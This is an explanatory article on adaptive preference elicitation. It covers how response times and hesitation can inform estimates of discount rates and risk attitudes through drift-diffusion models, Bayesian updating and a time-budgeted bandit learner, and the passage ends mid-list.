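# Adaptive Preference Elicitation That Responds to Hesitation and Slow Answers

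## What it means to adapt questions to how a person answers

Preference elicitation means asking people questions, usually choices between options, to estimate what they value. Economists use it to measure patience and attitudes to risk, marketing researchers to find out which product features matter to buyers, and public agencies to weigh policies. The aim is often to predict behaviour elsewhere. *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a financial services firm that might measure how heavily people discount the future to forecast who will repay a credit card on time.

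Adaptive questioning is based on the theory of utility, a number that represents how good an option is for a particular person. Given two options, the person tends to choose the one with the higher utility. Researchers can't observe utility directly, so they write a formula for it with one or a few unknown numbers, called preference parameters, and look for the values that best fit the person's choices. A parameter might capture how much someone dislikes losing money, or how much a delay reduces the appeal of a payment.

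Most procedures use only the person's choices. But a computer running the session can also record how the person made them, including the response time (from the display of the question to the answer), pauses, and a cursor wavering between two buttons. It is still an open question whether these cues can usefully guide the questioning during the session.

### $25 today or $40 in 30 days

Suppose a person chooses between $25 today and $40 in 30 days. A common formula, hyperbolic discounting, gives a sum x delayed by D days a present value of

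x / (1 + kD)

where k is the preference parameter. The larger k is, the less patient the person. With k = 0.01 the $40 is worth 40/1.3 today, or about $30.77, and the person should wait. With k = 0.03 it is worth about $21.05, and the person should take the $25. Somewhere between the two lies the indifference point, the value of k at which both options are equally good. Setting 25 = 40/(1 + 30k) gives 1 + 30k = 1.6, so k = 0.02. (Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, use this example but print 0.0125, an arithmetic slip. That figure comes out if one divides the $15 difference by $40 instead of $25.)

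One choice therefore shows only whether k is above or below 0.02, not by how much. To learn more, the researcher has to change the offer, which moves the indifference point. Replacing the $40 with $30 moves it to about 0.007, so only a rather patient person would wait. Replacing it with $50 moves the point to about 0.033.

People do not follow the formula exactly. Konovalov and Krajbich analysed an experiment in which each participant made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. Even with the best-fitting k for each person, the formula matched only 83% of the choices. The rest is choice noise, which a model has to allow for by predicting probabilities. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) uses a simple model that gives every option a positive weight. The chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of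 the options on offer, so an option with weight 3 is chosen over one with weight 1 three times in four.

If the weights grow exponentially with utility, the chance depends only on the strength of preference, meaning the difference in utility between the two options. For illustration, if each extra dollar of present value raises an option's weight by about 65%, a person with k = 0.01 behaves as follows.

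| Offer in 30 days, against $25 today | Indifference point | Present value of the offer if k = 0.01 | Chance that the person waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.007 | $23.08 | 28% |
| $40 | 0.02 | $30.77 | 95% |
| $50 | 0.033 | $38.46 | over 99% |

This person most often answers against their own preferences on the $30 question, which is the one closest to their k. Taken at face value, 28 in 100 of their answers to it would put k below 0.007, when it is really 0.01.

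Repeating questions would average out the noise, but people have limited patience, and the number of questions grows quickly. Comparing 15 options two at a time takes 105 judgments, as Calvo Pascual and Mazurek point out in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026). People also change how they decide as they get used to a task. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that gave each participant 144 choices between $20 now and a larger sum later. Because the $20 never changed, participants could learn to work out dollars per day of waiting and ignore everything else, a shortcut that probably has little to do with how people save or smoke. When Li and colleagues tested how well measured preferences predicted behaviour outside the task, the predictions were best after as few as seven questions. That limit isn't universal, but when so few questions are useful,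 a wasted one can be a sizeable share of them.

### Fixed, answer-adaptive and cue-adaptive protocols

In a fixed protocol, such as the standard multiple price list, the researcher sets the questions and their order before the session begins. *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences Using Field Experiments* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2004) describes the list's basic form, in which each row offers $100 today or $100 plus x tomorrow, and x rises from row to row. The row where a person switches to the later payment puts upper and lower bounds on their discount rate. A short list for the running example might offer $25 today against $30, $40 and $50 in 30 days. Someone who refuses the $30 but accepts the other two has a k between 0.007 and 0.02, assuming no noise in their answers. The drawback is that everyone answers every row, even though someone who would wait for $30 would almost certainly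 wait for $50.

An answer-adaptive protocol avoids much of this waste by basing each question on the person's earlier answers. The Global Preferences Survey, which reached 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012, used "staircases" of five linked choices. In its risk questions, a person who preferred a lottery to a sure payment was offered a larger sure payment in the next question, and one who took the sure payment was offered a smaller one. Five linked choices can sort people into 32 groups, while five rows of a price list can sort them into only six, one for each place where a consistent person might switch (counting those who never do). More elaborate protocols, such as the one in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, update the probabilities of a person's possible preferences after each answer and select the question expected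 to provide the most information.

A cue-adaptive protocol also uses how the person answered. Two people may have given identical answers so far, one promptly and the other after a lot of wavering. A staircase gives both the same next question, but a cue-adaptive protocol may give them different ones.

A protocol is cue-adaptive only if cues such as response times affect what the person is shown. In one experiment by Konovalov and Krajbich, 61 people made 30 risky choices each, and the session was answer-adaptive because a program selected each new choice based on the person's earlier ones. The researchers also measured response times and later learned a good deal from them, but the times did not affect which choices anyone saw, so the session was not cue-adaptive.

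Some of the clearest cue-adaptive systems come from surveys about facts. In *Bringing Features of Human Dialogue to Web Surveys*, Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007) built a questionnaire that could offer or display a definition when the respondent had not typed or clicked for a set time. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors skin conductance and mouse movement, and shows an explanation written by a language model when a classifier predicts that the respondent is struggling.

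A system that learns preferences can adapt to response times less visibly, without showing a help box. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices and response times in a single estimate of what a person values, which the system uses to choose its next query. In simulations built on three existing datasets, learners that used response times made fewer errors in identifying the best option than learners that used choices alone.

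A direct rule ("if the person is inactive for this long, show the definition") is easy to build and inspect, but the designer has to decide in advance what inactivity means. Adapting through the estimate requires a model that relates response time to strength of preference, often the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two barriers.

### What a system can change after a cue

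The order of the questions is the easiest thing to change. If a person stalls on a choice between $25 now and $40 later, the program can follow it with an easy one, such as $25 now or $80 later, or switch to another topic before returning to delayed payments.

The program can also change the questions' granularity, meaning how fine a distinction each one asks the person to make. Instead of moving from $40 to $30 or $50, it might move to $38 or $42, whose indifference points are about 0.017 and 0.023. Harrison and colleagues note that finer steps in the amount pin down a discount rate more precisely. This holds as long as the answers are dependable, but they become less dependable close to indifference. With the noise assumed in the table above, a person whose k is exactly 0.02 would accept $50 about 96% of the time but $42 only about 65% of the time.

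A third possibility is to change the wording or add help text. In the running example, the text could give the date the $40 will arrive and note that the person need do nothing more to receive it. In the survey by Conrad and colleagues, one question was how many people live in a house, and the definition excluded students living in college dormitories. But advocates of strictly standardised interviews hold that an interviewer who helps people interpret a question may also influence the reply. This worry seems more serious for preferences, where a sentence about how reliably the money will arrive can make waiting more attractive.

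Finally, the program can stop asking questions. If a person hesitates at $40, then at $42, then at $38, further questions may reveal nothing more, and the researcher can record a k of about 0.02. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek argue, for a related case, that when two options are almost tied, finding the better one may take many questions, although the person would lose little by choosing either. Their stopping rule uses only answers. In simulations with a 5% tolerance for loss, it saved between 11% and 36% of the additional comparisons that the budget allowed. A cue-adaptive rule might stop earlier still, provided that hesitation does indicate a near-tie.

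### Why a slow answer is hard to read

That proviso is a difficulty throughout the subject. Suppose the person has been answering in about four seconds, and now takes the $40 after twenty. They may find the two options nearly equal, in which case k is close to 0.02 and the program should ask a finer question or none at all. They may have misread the offer, perhaps as $40 spread over 30 days, in which case the choice is weak evidence about k and the program should explain the offer and ask again. They may have been working out which bills fall due next month, in which case the program should leave them to think, and their answer may deserve more trust than a quick one. Or they may have looked away to read a message, in which case the program should keep the choice and discard the response time.

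Mixing these up leads a program to ask the wrong questions. Suppose someone has k = 0.005, so the $40 is worth about $34.78 to them today. The choice is easy, but they answer slowly because the phone rings. A program that treats every slow answer as a near-tie will place k just below 0.02, almost four times too high. It will then waste two questions offering $38 and $42, both of which this person accepts without hesitation.

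Survey researchers have also had trouble interpreting slow answers. Matjašič, Vehovar and Lozar Manfreda (2018), in *Web Survey Paradata on Response Time Outliers*, report that earlier studies have attributed long response times to deeper thought by motivated respondents, interruptions and multitasking, complicated questions, ambivalence, and lack of knowledge. Answering involves understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment and giving the reply, and a single response time cannot show which of these steps took long. Of the 28 papers that Matjašič and colleagues reviewed, 20 dropped the outliers, and the cut-offs for slowness differed widely (two standard deviations above the mean in some papers, the slowest 1% in others, six times the average in one). Survey analysts can try several cut-offs after collecting the data, but a live system has to interpret a slow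 answer before it shows the next question.

Slow answers are hard to interpret partly because people differ in their usual pace. Conrad and colleagues observe that a delay may signal a need for clarification in someone who is usually quick, but probably does not in someone who is usually slow. Liu and colleagues criticize rules such as offering help after 30 seconds of inactivity for the same reason. Comparing each person with their own baseline accounts for these differences, but it does not show why an answer was slow. An answer that is slow by the person's own standards can still come from a near-tie between options, a misreading, careful thought or a ringing phone. Konovalov and Krajbich, who are generally optimistic about inferring preferences from response times, concede that one researcher could take a slow response to mean that the person is very well informed, while another could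 take the same response to mean that the person has no evidence either way.

Conrad and colleagues asked factual questions and had respondents answer on behalf of fictional households. Every question had a correct answer, so the researchers could check whether the definitions improved accuracy. A choice between $25 and $40 has no known correct answer to check against. If a program misreads a pause, displays help and then gets a different choice, the researcher cannot tell from that choice alone whether the help cleared up a misunderstanding or shifted the preference.

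## What a slow answer reveals about a preference

To learn anything about k from a slow answer, a program needs a theory of how long choices take. Most work on preferences and timing uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Economists could adopt it easily because it contains a formula they already knew. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that the model reduces to logit if one ignores the times. Logit is the formula used to calculate the chances of waiting in the earlier table for the $25 question.

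### The drift-diffusion model

The model describes a choice between options A and B in four steps.

1. The person takes in the question. This uses up a fixed non-decision time, which usually also covers pressing the button.
2. Evidence then starts at zero and wanders up and down. Its average speed is the drift v, the utility of A minus the utility of B. After t seconds the evidence equals vt plus a random error with variance t.
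3. There is a barrier at a and another at -a. If the evidence reaches a first, the person chooses A. If it reaches -a first, the person chooses B.
4. The response time is the non-decision time plus the time the evidence took to reach a barrier.

Two formulas follow, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also uses:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(-2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av), or a² if v = 0

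The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so for a strong preference the mean time is close to a/v, the distance divided by the speed. With a = 1, the formulas give these values.

| Drift v | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

Near indifference, the choices carry most of the information. Between v = 0 and v = 0.5, the chance of choosing the better option rises from 50% to 73%, while the mean time falls by only 8%. For strong preferences, the times carry most of the information. Between v = 2 and v = 3, the chance of choosing the better option changes so little that a researcher would need hundreds of choices to notice, but the mean time falls by almost a third.

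The same thing happens in the running example. With a = 1 and the noise assumed earlier, each dollar of present value adds 0.25 to the drift. A person with k = 0.01 needs 0.93 seconds on average to decide about $30 in 30 days, 0.62 seconds for $40 and 0.30 seconds for $50. This person almost always accepts both the $40 and the $50, so the choices hardly distinguish the two offers. But the decision about $50 takes about half as long, and estimators that combine choices and response times use this difference.

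The barrier a represents caution. A cautious person waits for more evidence before choosing, so they are slower and more consistent. A program that uses only average response time therefore cannot always distinguish someone with a clear preference from someone with none. For example, a person with a = 2 and a clear preference of v = 2 takes 1.0 second on average and picks the better option more than 99.9% of the time. A person with a = 1 and no preference also takes 1.0 second on average, but picks each option half the time.

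### Why long times are more informative than short ones

Noise sometimes carries the evidence to a barrier almost at once, whatever the drift, so a quick answer can occur at any strength of preference. A slow answer is very unlikely when the preference is strong, because the evidence would have to stay between the barriers the whole time despite a strong drift. Average response times hide this useful asymmetry.

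With a = 1 again, about 31% of decisions at a tie (v = 0) take less than half a second, compared with 64% when there is a clear preference (v = 2). About 11% of decisions at the tie take more than two seconds, compared with only 0.3% when the preference is clear. If a program starts by treating the two cases as equally likely, it should favour the clear preference by about 2 to 1 after a decision of under half a second, and the tie by about 38 to 1 after one of over two seconds.

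Those odds assume that nothing outside the model affects response time. If one answer in a hundred runs past two seconds because of an interruption, regardless of the preference, the odds drop from 38 to 1 to about 9 to 1. If one answer in ten does so, they drop to about 2 to 1, and the long time is no more informative than the short one. Interruptions therefore do the most damage to the part of the distribution that has the most information about indifference.

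People take longest over the choices where they have least to lose. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) acknowledge this paradox in *Time Will Tell*, and argue that discovering one is indifferent takes longer than recognising a clear preference. The person doesn't know in advance that the two options are nearly equal.

### Evidence from choices about risk, delay and fairness

Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether this relationship is strong enough to be useful, using three kinds of choice:

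- **Risk.** Participants chose between a sure amount and a 50/50 lottery with a possible loss, with no time limit. Besides the 61 people in the answer-adaptive session, another 39 faced 138 fixed problems twice each. The parameter is loss aversion, how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain.
- **Delay.** The 41 people who made the 216 choices about $25 now did so in a brain scanner, with offers of up to $54 later and three seconds for each choice. The parameter is k.
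- **Fairness.** Also in a scanner, 30 people divided money between themselves and a stranger, with ten seconds for each choice. One parameter captures dislike of having less than the other person, and a second captures dislike of having more.

The researchers first estimated each person's parameters from choices alone, then looked at how far each question's indifference point was from that person's parameter. In every dataset, response times were longest where that distance was zero.

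The next test used a single answer. All 61 people in the adaptive session were first asked whether they would accept a 50/50 lottery that would win $12 or lose $7.50. A person with a loss aversion of 12/7.5 = 1.6 is indifferent. Of the 61, 44 refused, and from that choice alone one can infer only that their loss aversion is probably above 1.6. But those who refused slowly should be closer to 1.6 than those who refused at once. In this group, the rank correlation between slowness and low loss aversion was 0.43. Among the 17 who accepted, slowness went with high loss aversion, again as predicted. The rank correlation was 0.41, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.1), which isn't surprising with 17 people.

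A correlation of 0.43 is a lot to get from one answer, since the choice itself gives no ranking within the group. It is still far too weak to place an individual confidently.

Konovalov and Krajbich then tried three ways of recovering preferences from more answers. In the first, they took a few questions that most people answered the same way and ranked the people who gave that answer by their median response time. In the second, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to the response times without using the choices. In the third, which was much cruder, they averaged the indifference points of the questions that produced the slowest tenth of a person's answers. For the delay task, this means taking the slowest 21 or so of 216 answers and averaging the values of k at which those offers would be ties. The table gives the correlation of each result with the choice-based estimates.

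| Parameter | Lopsided questions | Drift-diffusion fit to times | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Impatience (k) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of having less | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of having more | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The crude method beat the full model in all four cases. This fits the asymmetry above, because the crude method discards quick answers, which are consistent with a wide range of preferences. A random tenth of the answers predicted nothing. The model fits in the table assume the same caution and non-decision time for everyone. When the researchers fitted each person separately, most correlations rose, but in the delay task they had to drop 16 of the 39 people because they could not estimate those people's parameters reliably.

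The slowest-tenth estimate can never fall outside the range of the questions asked, and it needs many questions, because a tenth of a seven-question session is less than one answer. The correlations use the person's own choices in the same session as the benchmark, so they show that times and choices agree, not that either predicts what people do elsewhere. The researchers also left the adaptive session out of these analyses, because its questions move towards indifference while people are speeding up with practice.

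Response times can reveal which option someone prefers even when their choices are hidden. A single time indicates only how close the person is to indifference, not which option they favor, but a second question can show the direction. Suppose someone takes five seconds to choose between $25 now and $40 later, then four seconds to choose between $25 now and $50 later. Raising the later payment made the decision easier, so they were probably leaning towards waiting. A second answer that took six seconds would instead suggest that they were leaning towards the $25. Real response times are noisy, so the same inference takes many more than two questions.

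#### Slow choices are less stable

If slow answers come from near-ties, people should often change them when asked again. Among repeated questions in the risk task, choices that people later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds the first time, against 1.4 seconds for choices they kept. In the delay task the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. Slow choices also agreed less with the person's other choices. In the risk task, the fitted preferences matched 89% of the faster half of choices and 80% of the slower half. The gap was six to eight percentage points in the other tasks.

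The simplest drift-diffusion model only partly explains why slow choices are less consistent. If the drift and barriers are fixed, it predicts that slow choices are exactly as accurate as fast ones. Slow choices are then less accurate overall only because more of them come from questions with a small drift. But Konovalov and Krajbich found slow choices less consistent even after controlling for the estimated difference in value. They suggest that the drift may vary between attempts at the same question, making it harder on some occasions than on others, or that the evidence may start closer to the barrier for the option the person usually prefers. In another version of the model, the barriers close in over time, so late choices rest on less evidence. The reasoning is that after a long, inconclusive search, the options are probably close and further thought isn't worth much.

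#### Other tasks

The pattern has appeared in more than one laboratory. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) analyzed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Response times contained information about preferences that the choices alone did not, even though the drift-diffusion model was only an approximation.

*Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments* (Fernandez, Erickson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern, but one that only partly fits the model. The study asked 425 people online to act as physicians and decide whether to recommend a treatment that might cure a cognitive problem or make it worse. In an exploratory analysis, people recommended the treatment faster when a cure was more likely and rejected it faster when harm was more likely, as the model predicts. But in the model,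 drift is the net difference between the options, so a higher risk of harm should also have slowed recommendations, and the data showed no such slowing. People in this task may have mainly looked for a good reason to choose one option and stopped once they had it.

### What times establish without a formula for the noise

All the estimates so far assume some shape for the noise, and this assumption matters. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors show that a person who chooses A 60% of the time when offered the same choice repeatedly may not prefer A.

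In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The person's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, so that they take the sure payment 60% of the time. On those occasions they prefer it by at most 0.83 units of utility, but on the others they prefer the lottery by as much as 2.31. Averaged over all occasions, the lottery's utility is higher by about 0.05. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment, and no number of further choices would correct the mistake.

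Response times can help because they carry information about the size of the lean. The authors assume that the larger the difference in utility at the moment of choice, the faster the answer, without specifying how much faster. Let p be the share of occasions on which the person chooses A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A answers and B answers given within t seconds. The data reveal a preference for A if

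F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 - p)) F_A(t) for every t.

In other words, the person must have given at least as many A answers as B answers within any time limit. Suppose someone faces the $25 or $40 choice 100 times and waits on 60 of them. If "wait" leads among the answers given within one second, within two seconds and within every other limit, they prefer waiting. If the quickest answers are mostly "take the $25", the 60 to 40 majority isn't enough to show that they prefer waiting, because those quick answers may come from a few very strong leanings toward the $25.

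Fast answers correspond to large differences, so if A leads at every deadline, then differences above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B. The average difference must then favour A too. In the lottery example, the fastest answers all favour the lottery but most answers favour the sure payment. Neither option leads at every deadline, so the condition can't be used to infer which one is preferred on average.

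Data from a drift-diffusion model always meet the condition, since a positive drift puts A ahead at every deadline. A researcher who accepts that model therefore loses nothing by using the weaker assumption. For the symmetric models that economists usually use, the conclusion still holds when the response times contain extra noise, provided the noise is unrelated to the utilities. Delays from random phone calls would meet this requirement, but delays because one option takes longer to read might not.

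The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that fast answers reflect strong preferences. It also requires a distribution of response times for the same question, which a live session almost never has.

#### A test on new choices

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested a related result that does assume symmetric noise. If someone chooses lottery X over a reference lottery quickly, but chooses lottery Y over the same reference slowly, they should prefer X to Y, even if they have never seen the two together.

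When both choices and times vary, the right measure of "quickly" combines speed with how often the person chose the option, so neither the mean nor the median time works. With 100 answers to each question, this means comparing the time of the 50th fastest answer in favour of X with the time of the 50th fastest answer in favour of Y. If the person chose X 90 times and Y only 60 times, the 50th answer comes near the middle of the X times but near the slow end of the Y times.

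Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied this to two existing datasets. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each between lotteries, and in the second, 30 people made 200 each. Using only the choices that involved the reference lottery, the method correctly predicted 76% of the remaining choices in the first dataset and 72% in the second. Standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for the noise, correctly predicted at most 60% and 59% from the same choices.

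This is a large gap, but response times may not explain all of it. The new method also drops the utility formula, and a bad formula can cause large errors by itself. The method lost its advantage when the researchers assumed that the noise has the same shape for every pair of lotteries, which they did to predict how often people would choose each option. At least one standard method then did better in each dataset. In the larger one, the average error was 21 percentage points with response times and 14 with the best standard method.

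### Slow because undecided, or slow because careful

Many psychologists instead read a slow answer as a sign of careful thought, and therefore as one that deserves more trust. In dual-process theories, a fast, intuitive process proposes an answer, and a slower, deliberate one may check or replace it. Lindberg and Stemmer (2022) take this view in *Choice experiment selection of tourism destinations in a dual process theory framework*. They asked 483 visitors to Norwegian hiking and biking areas to make four choices each between holiday packages, and used response time as an indicator of deliberation.

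Some of the results fit that reading well. People who described themselves as rational decision-makers took longer, and people who said they relied on gut feeling were quicker. Half the participants, picked at random, read a paragraph asking them to take their time because the destinations might use the answers for investment decisions, and they took about 14% longer. But people were also slower when the packages were closer in estimated utility, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Both explanations apply to the same data, along with several others that have little to do with either.

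| Change | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| Second question instead of first | 39% shorter |
| Fourth question instead of first | 62% shorter |
| Instruction to take one's time | 14% longer |
| One point more rational, on a seven-point scale | 6% longer |
| One point more intuitive, on a seven-point scale | 8% shorter |
| Screen 1,000 pixels longer | 12% shorter |
| Packages further apart in utility, by one standard deviation | 3% shorter |
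| Aged 60 or over, compared with the youngest group | 22% longer, but not statistically significant |

This list is discouraging for inferring preferences from response times, because practice affects the times far more than the difference in utility does. A program that ignored practice would infer that people are nearly indifferent on the first question and have firm views by the fourth. The 3% is probably too low, because Lindberg and Stemmer calculated utilities from a model of average tastes at each site, and a choice that is nearly a tie for the average visitor may be easy for a particular one. But a program doesn't know individual tastes at the start of a session either.

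The researchers removed the roughly 13% of times that were ten minutes or more, assuming that people had left the task. With that many interruptions, the 38 to 1 odds in favour of a tie would fall to less than 2 to 1, unless the program could also detect and discard them.

Complexity and stakes also affect response times, as Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge. A choice can be easy even when the options are close in value. Nobody hesitates between $25 today and $25.50 today, because the second is better in every respect. A choice between two packages with six features each may take a while even for someone who strongly prefers one, because there is a lot to read. The delay and risk choices in the earlier experiments took one to three seconds on average. The typical holiday choice took about 20 seconds, and it is unclear whether the same process accounts for the extra time.

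### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The two readings differ on how reliable slow answers are, so the most direct test is to ask the question again. In the drift-diffusion model, a small drift rate v makes answers slow and unstable, whereas a high barrier a makes them slow and stable. Deliberation may be a different kind of thinking, as dual-process theories posit, and not just a higher barrier, but those theories also predict that careful answers should hold up better. Repeated questions support the indifference reading for quick choices about money, where people reversed slow answers more often. There is no such result here for choices that take 20 seconds or more.

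A researcher can also vary the offer. If someone is slow at $40 because the two options are nearly tied for them, they should speed up when the later payment rises to $80 or falls to $26. If they are slow because they find delayed payments confusing or want to work out the consequences carefully, they should be slow at all three amounts. The researcher needs several answers from the same person to test this, and has to keep the wording constant and allow for the effect of practice.

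A third approach is to remove the conflict between intuition and reflection and see how response times change. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, did this with 158 students and questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The researchers paired each question with one of similar length that had no such conflict, either because the intuitive answer was correct or because there was no intuitive answer and people had to work it out.

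On puzzles of this type, people answered faster when intuition gave the right answer and slower when they had no intuition to follow. The slower answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that slowness always means a struggle between two attractive options, because the researchers had removed that struggle. Results were mixed for probability questions, which took longer to answer. All the questions had correct answers, so the results show that deliberation can dominate response times, but not that it does when people state preferences.

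The same study explains why comparing different people is risky. Suppose people make more mistakes when they rush, so each person's errors are faster than their correct answers. If the people who are usually right also think faster, a comparison across people could still show errors as slower. Researchers who ask each person a question only once cannot rule this out. The ranking of 61 people by one answer has the same problem, since some of the slow refusals may have come from people who were slow at everything.

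Random assignment avoids that problem. Lindberg and Stemmer's instruction slowed people down for a reason unrelated to how close the options were, but the researchers measured only its effect on time, not on the consistency of people's choices. A stronger test would be to give the instruction to a random half of the participants and repeat some of the questions later. If the extra seconds made answers more stable, it would be reasonable for a program to treat an answer that a person slowed down to consider as more reliable than one that was slow without any prompting.

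## Estimating preferences from choices and times together

A program that reacts to a slow answer during a session has to combine the choice and its time into one estimate, which it can do with Bayes' rule. The program starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of k. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by how likely that choice and time would be if that value of k were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probabilities, called the posterior, serve as the prior for the next question.

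### One timed answer

The likelihoods come from the drift-diffusion model. Let c be +1 if the person waits for the $40 and -1 if they take the $25, and let t be the decision time. With unit noise and barriers at a and -a, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* gives a likelihood for that choice at that time proportional to

exp(avc - v²t/2)

The term avc depends on the choice and makes drifts towards the chosen option more probable. The term v²t/2 depends on the time but not on the choice. It makes strong preferences in either direction less probable, and this effect grows with the time the person took. The full formula has another factor that depends on t and a, but it is the same for every k and cancels in the rescaling.

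For example, let a = 1, and let the drift be 0.2 for each dollar by which the present value of the $40 exceeds $25. This is slightly less than the 0.25 used earlier, so the choices are a little noisier. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 or 0.05. The drifts are then 1.96, 0.52, -0.43 and -1.80. If the person chooses the $40 after 0.3 seconds, the formula gives 3.98, 1.61, 0.63 and 0.10. These sum to about 6.3, so the posterior probability of k = 0.005 is 3.98/6.3, or 0.63. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

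| What the program observes | k = 0.005 | k = 0.015 | k = 0.025 | k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $40 chosen, time ignored | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| $40 chosen after 0.3 seconds | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| $40 chosen after 2 seconds | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The slow answer changes the estimate far more than the fast one does, as the asymmetry between short and long times suggests. It also makes the direction of the preference less certain: the probability that k is below the indifference point of 0.02 falls from 0.84, given the choice alone, to a little over 0.7, given that the choice took two seconds. The three posteriors would lead a program to different next questions.

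### Caution and interruptions

The calculation treats the barrier a as known, but it rarely is at the start of a session. If the person is more cautious, with a = 2, the same two-second answer gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.00. The most patient value is almost four times as likely as with a = 1, because two seconds isn't slow for someone so cautious.

The program also needs to allow for interruptions, such as a ringing phone. Suppose one answer in ten has a decision time that is unrelated to the preference and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and ten seconds. The table shows how the probability of k = 0.005 changes after the person chooses the $40.

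| Decision time | No allowance for interruptions | Allowance for one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 seconds | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 4 seconds | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 6 seconds | 0.00 | 0.47 |

When the model allows for interruptions, a two-second answer still suggests a near-tie, but a six-second answer almost certainly reflects an interruption, so the posterior returns to roughly what the choice alone would give (0.48). The allowance barely changes the estimate when the answer is fast. A program can therefore handle very slow answers without a fixed cut-off if it has a reasonable estimate of how often people are interrupted.

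### Dividing the average choice by the average time

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* takes a shortcut. Its researchers wanted an estimate that a live system could compute quickly for options with many features, and they considered the usual ways of fitting the drift-diffusion model too slow. If choices count as +1 and -1, the average choice in the model is tanh(av), and the average decision time is (a/v) tanh(av). Dividing one by the other removes the awkward function:

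average choice / average decision time = v/a

Suppose a person answers the $40 question ten times, chooses to wait for the $40 nine times, and spends a total of seven seconds deciding. The choices add up to 9 - 1 = 8, and dividing by the seven seconds gives 8/7, or about 1.14. With a = 1 and 0.2 of drift per dollar, the $40 is worth about $5.71 more than the $25 to this person, so k is about 0.01.

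The ratio still gives a finite estimate when the choices are unanimous. If the person chooses to wait all ten times, an estimate from the choices alone is infinite, because no finite preference makes the other answer impossible. The ratio is 10 divided by the total time, so it is 2 if the ten decisions took five seconds in total and 3.3 if they took three.

In the paper, each option has a list of features, such as a person's ratings of the foods in it, and its utility is a weighted sum of those features. The researchers compute the ratio for every question and use ordinary linear regression to estimate the weights divided by the barrier a. These estimates can't distinguish a strong preference from a low barrier, but they still give the correct ranking of the options. Hyperbolic discounting isn't a weighted sum of features, so estimating k would require a different fitting method.

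The shortcut works best with several answers to the same question. A single answer given after 0.1 seconds has a ratio of 10 or -10, no matter how weak the preference is.

#### Why times help most on easy questions

The researchers compared how much each answer contributes to the estimate. When an estimator uses only choices, an answer's weight is a² times the variance of the choice. When it also uses times, the weight is the average decision time. Both weights are shown below for a = 1.

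| Drift v | Weight from the choice alone | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The paper's example of easy questions is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips look identical, but a customer who skips one item instantly and another after some thought probably likes the second one better.

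The researchers conclude that decision times may not improve the estimate when most questions are hard. Their guarantee for the ratio method gives every answer the same weight, equal to the shortest average decision time among all the questions asked. If a session consists mostly of near-ties but includes one question with a drift of 3, that weight is 0.33 for every answer, whereas with choices alone the weight on the near-ties would be close to 1.

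This weakness comes from the shortcut, not the times themselves. The joint likelihood weights each question by its average decision time, which is never less than the weight from the choice alone. If the drift-diffusion model is right, a program that uses the full likelihood loses nothing by including the times on hard questions.

#### A learner with a time budget

The paper then uses the estimator to choose questions. The task is a bandit problem, in which a learner has to find the best of several options by trying them. Here it tries them by asking the person to compare them, and it has a fixed amount of the person's time to spend. The algorithm works in phases:

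1. It divides the time budget evenly among the phases, holding back a small buffer in each.
2. It works out how often to ask each question in the current phase, then draws questions at random with those frequencies until the phase's time runs out.
3. It estimates the person's utilities from the answers.
4. It keeps the options with the highest estimates, drops the rest, and starts the next phase.

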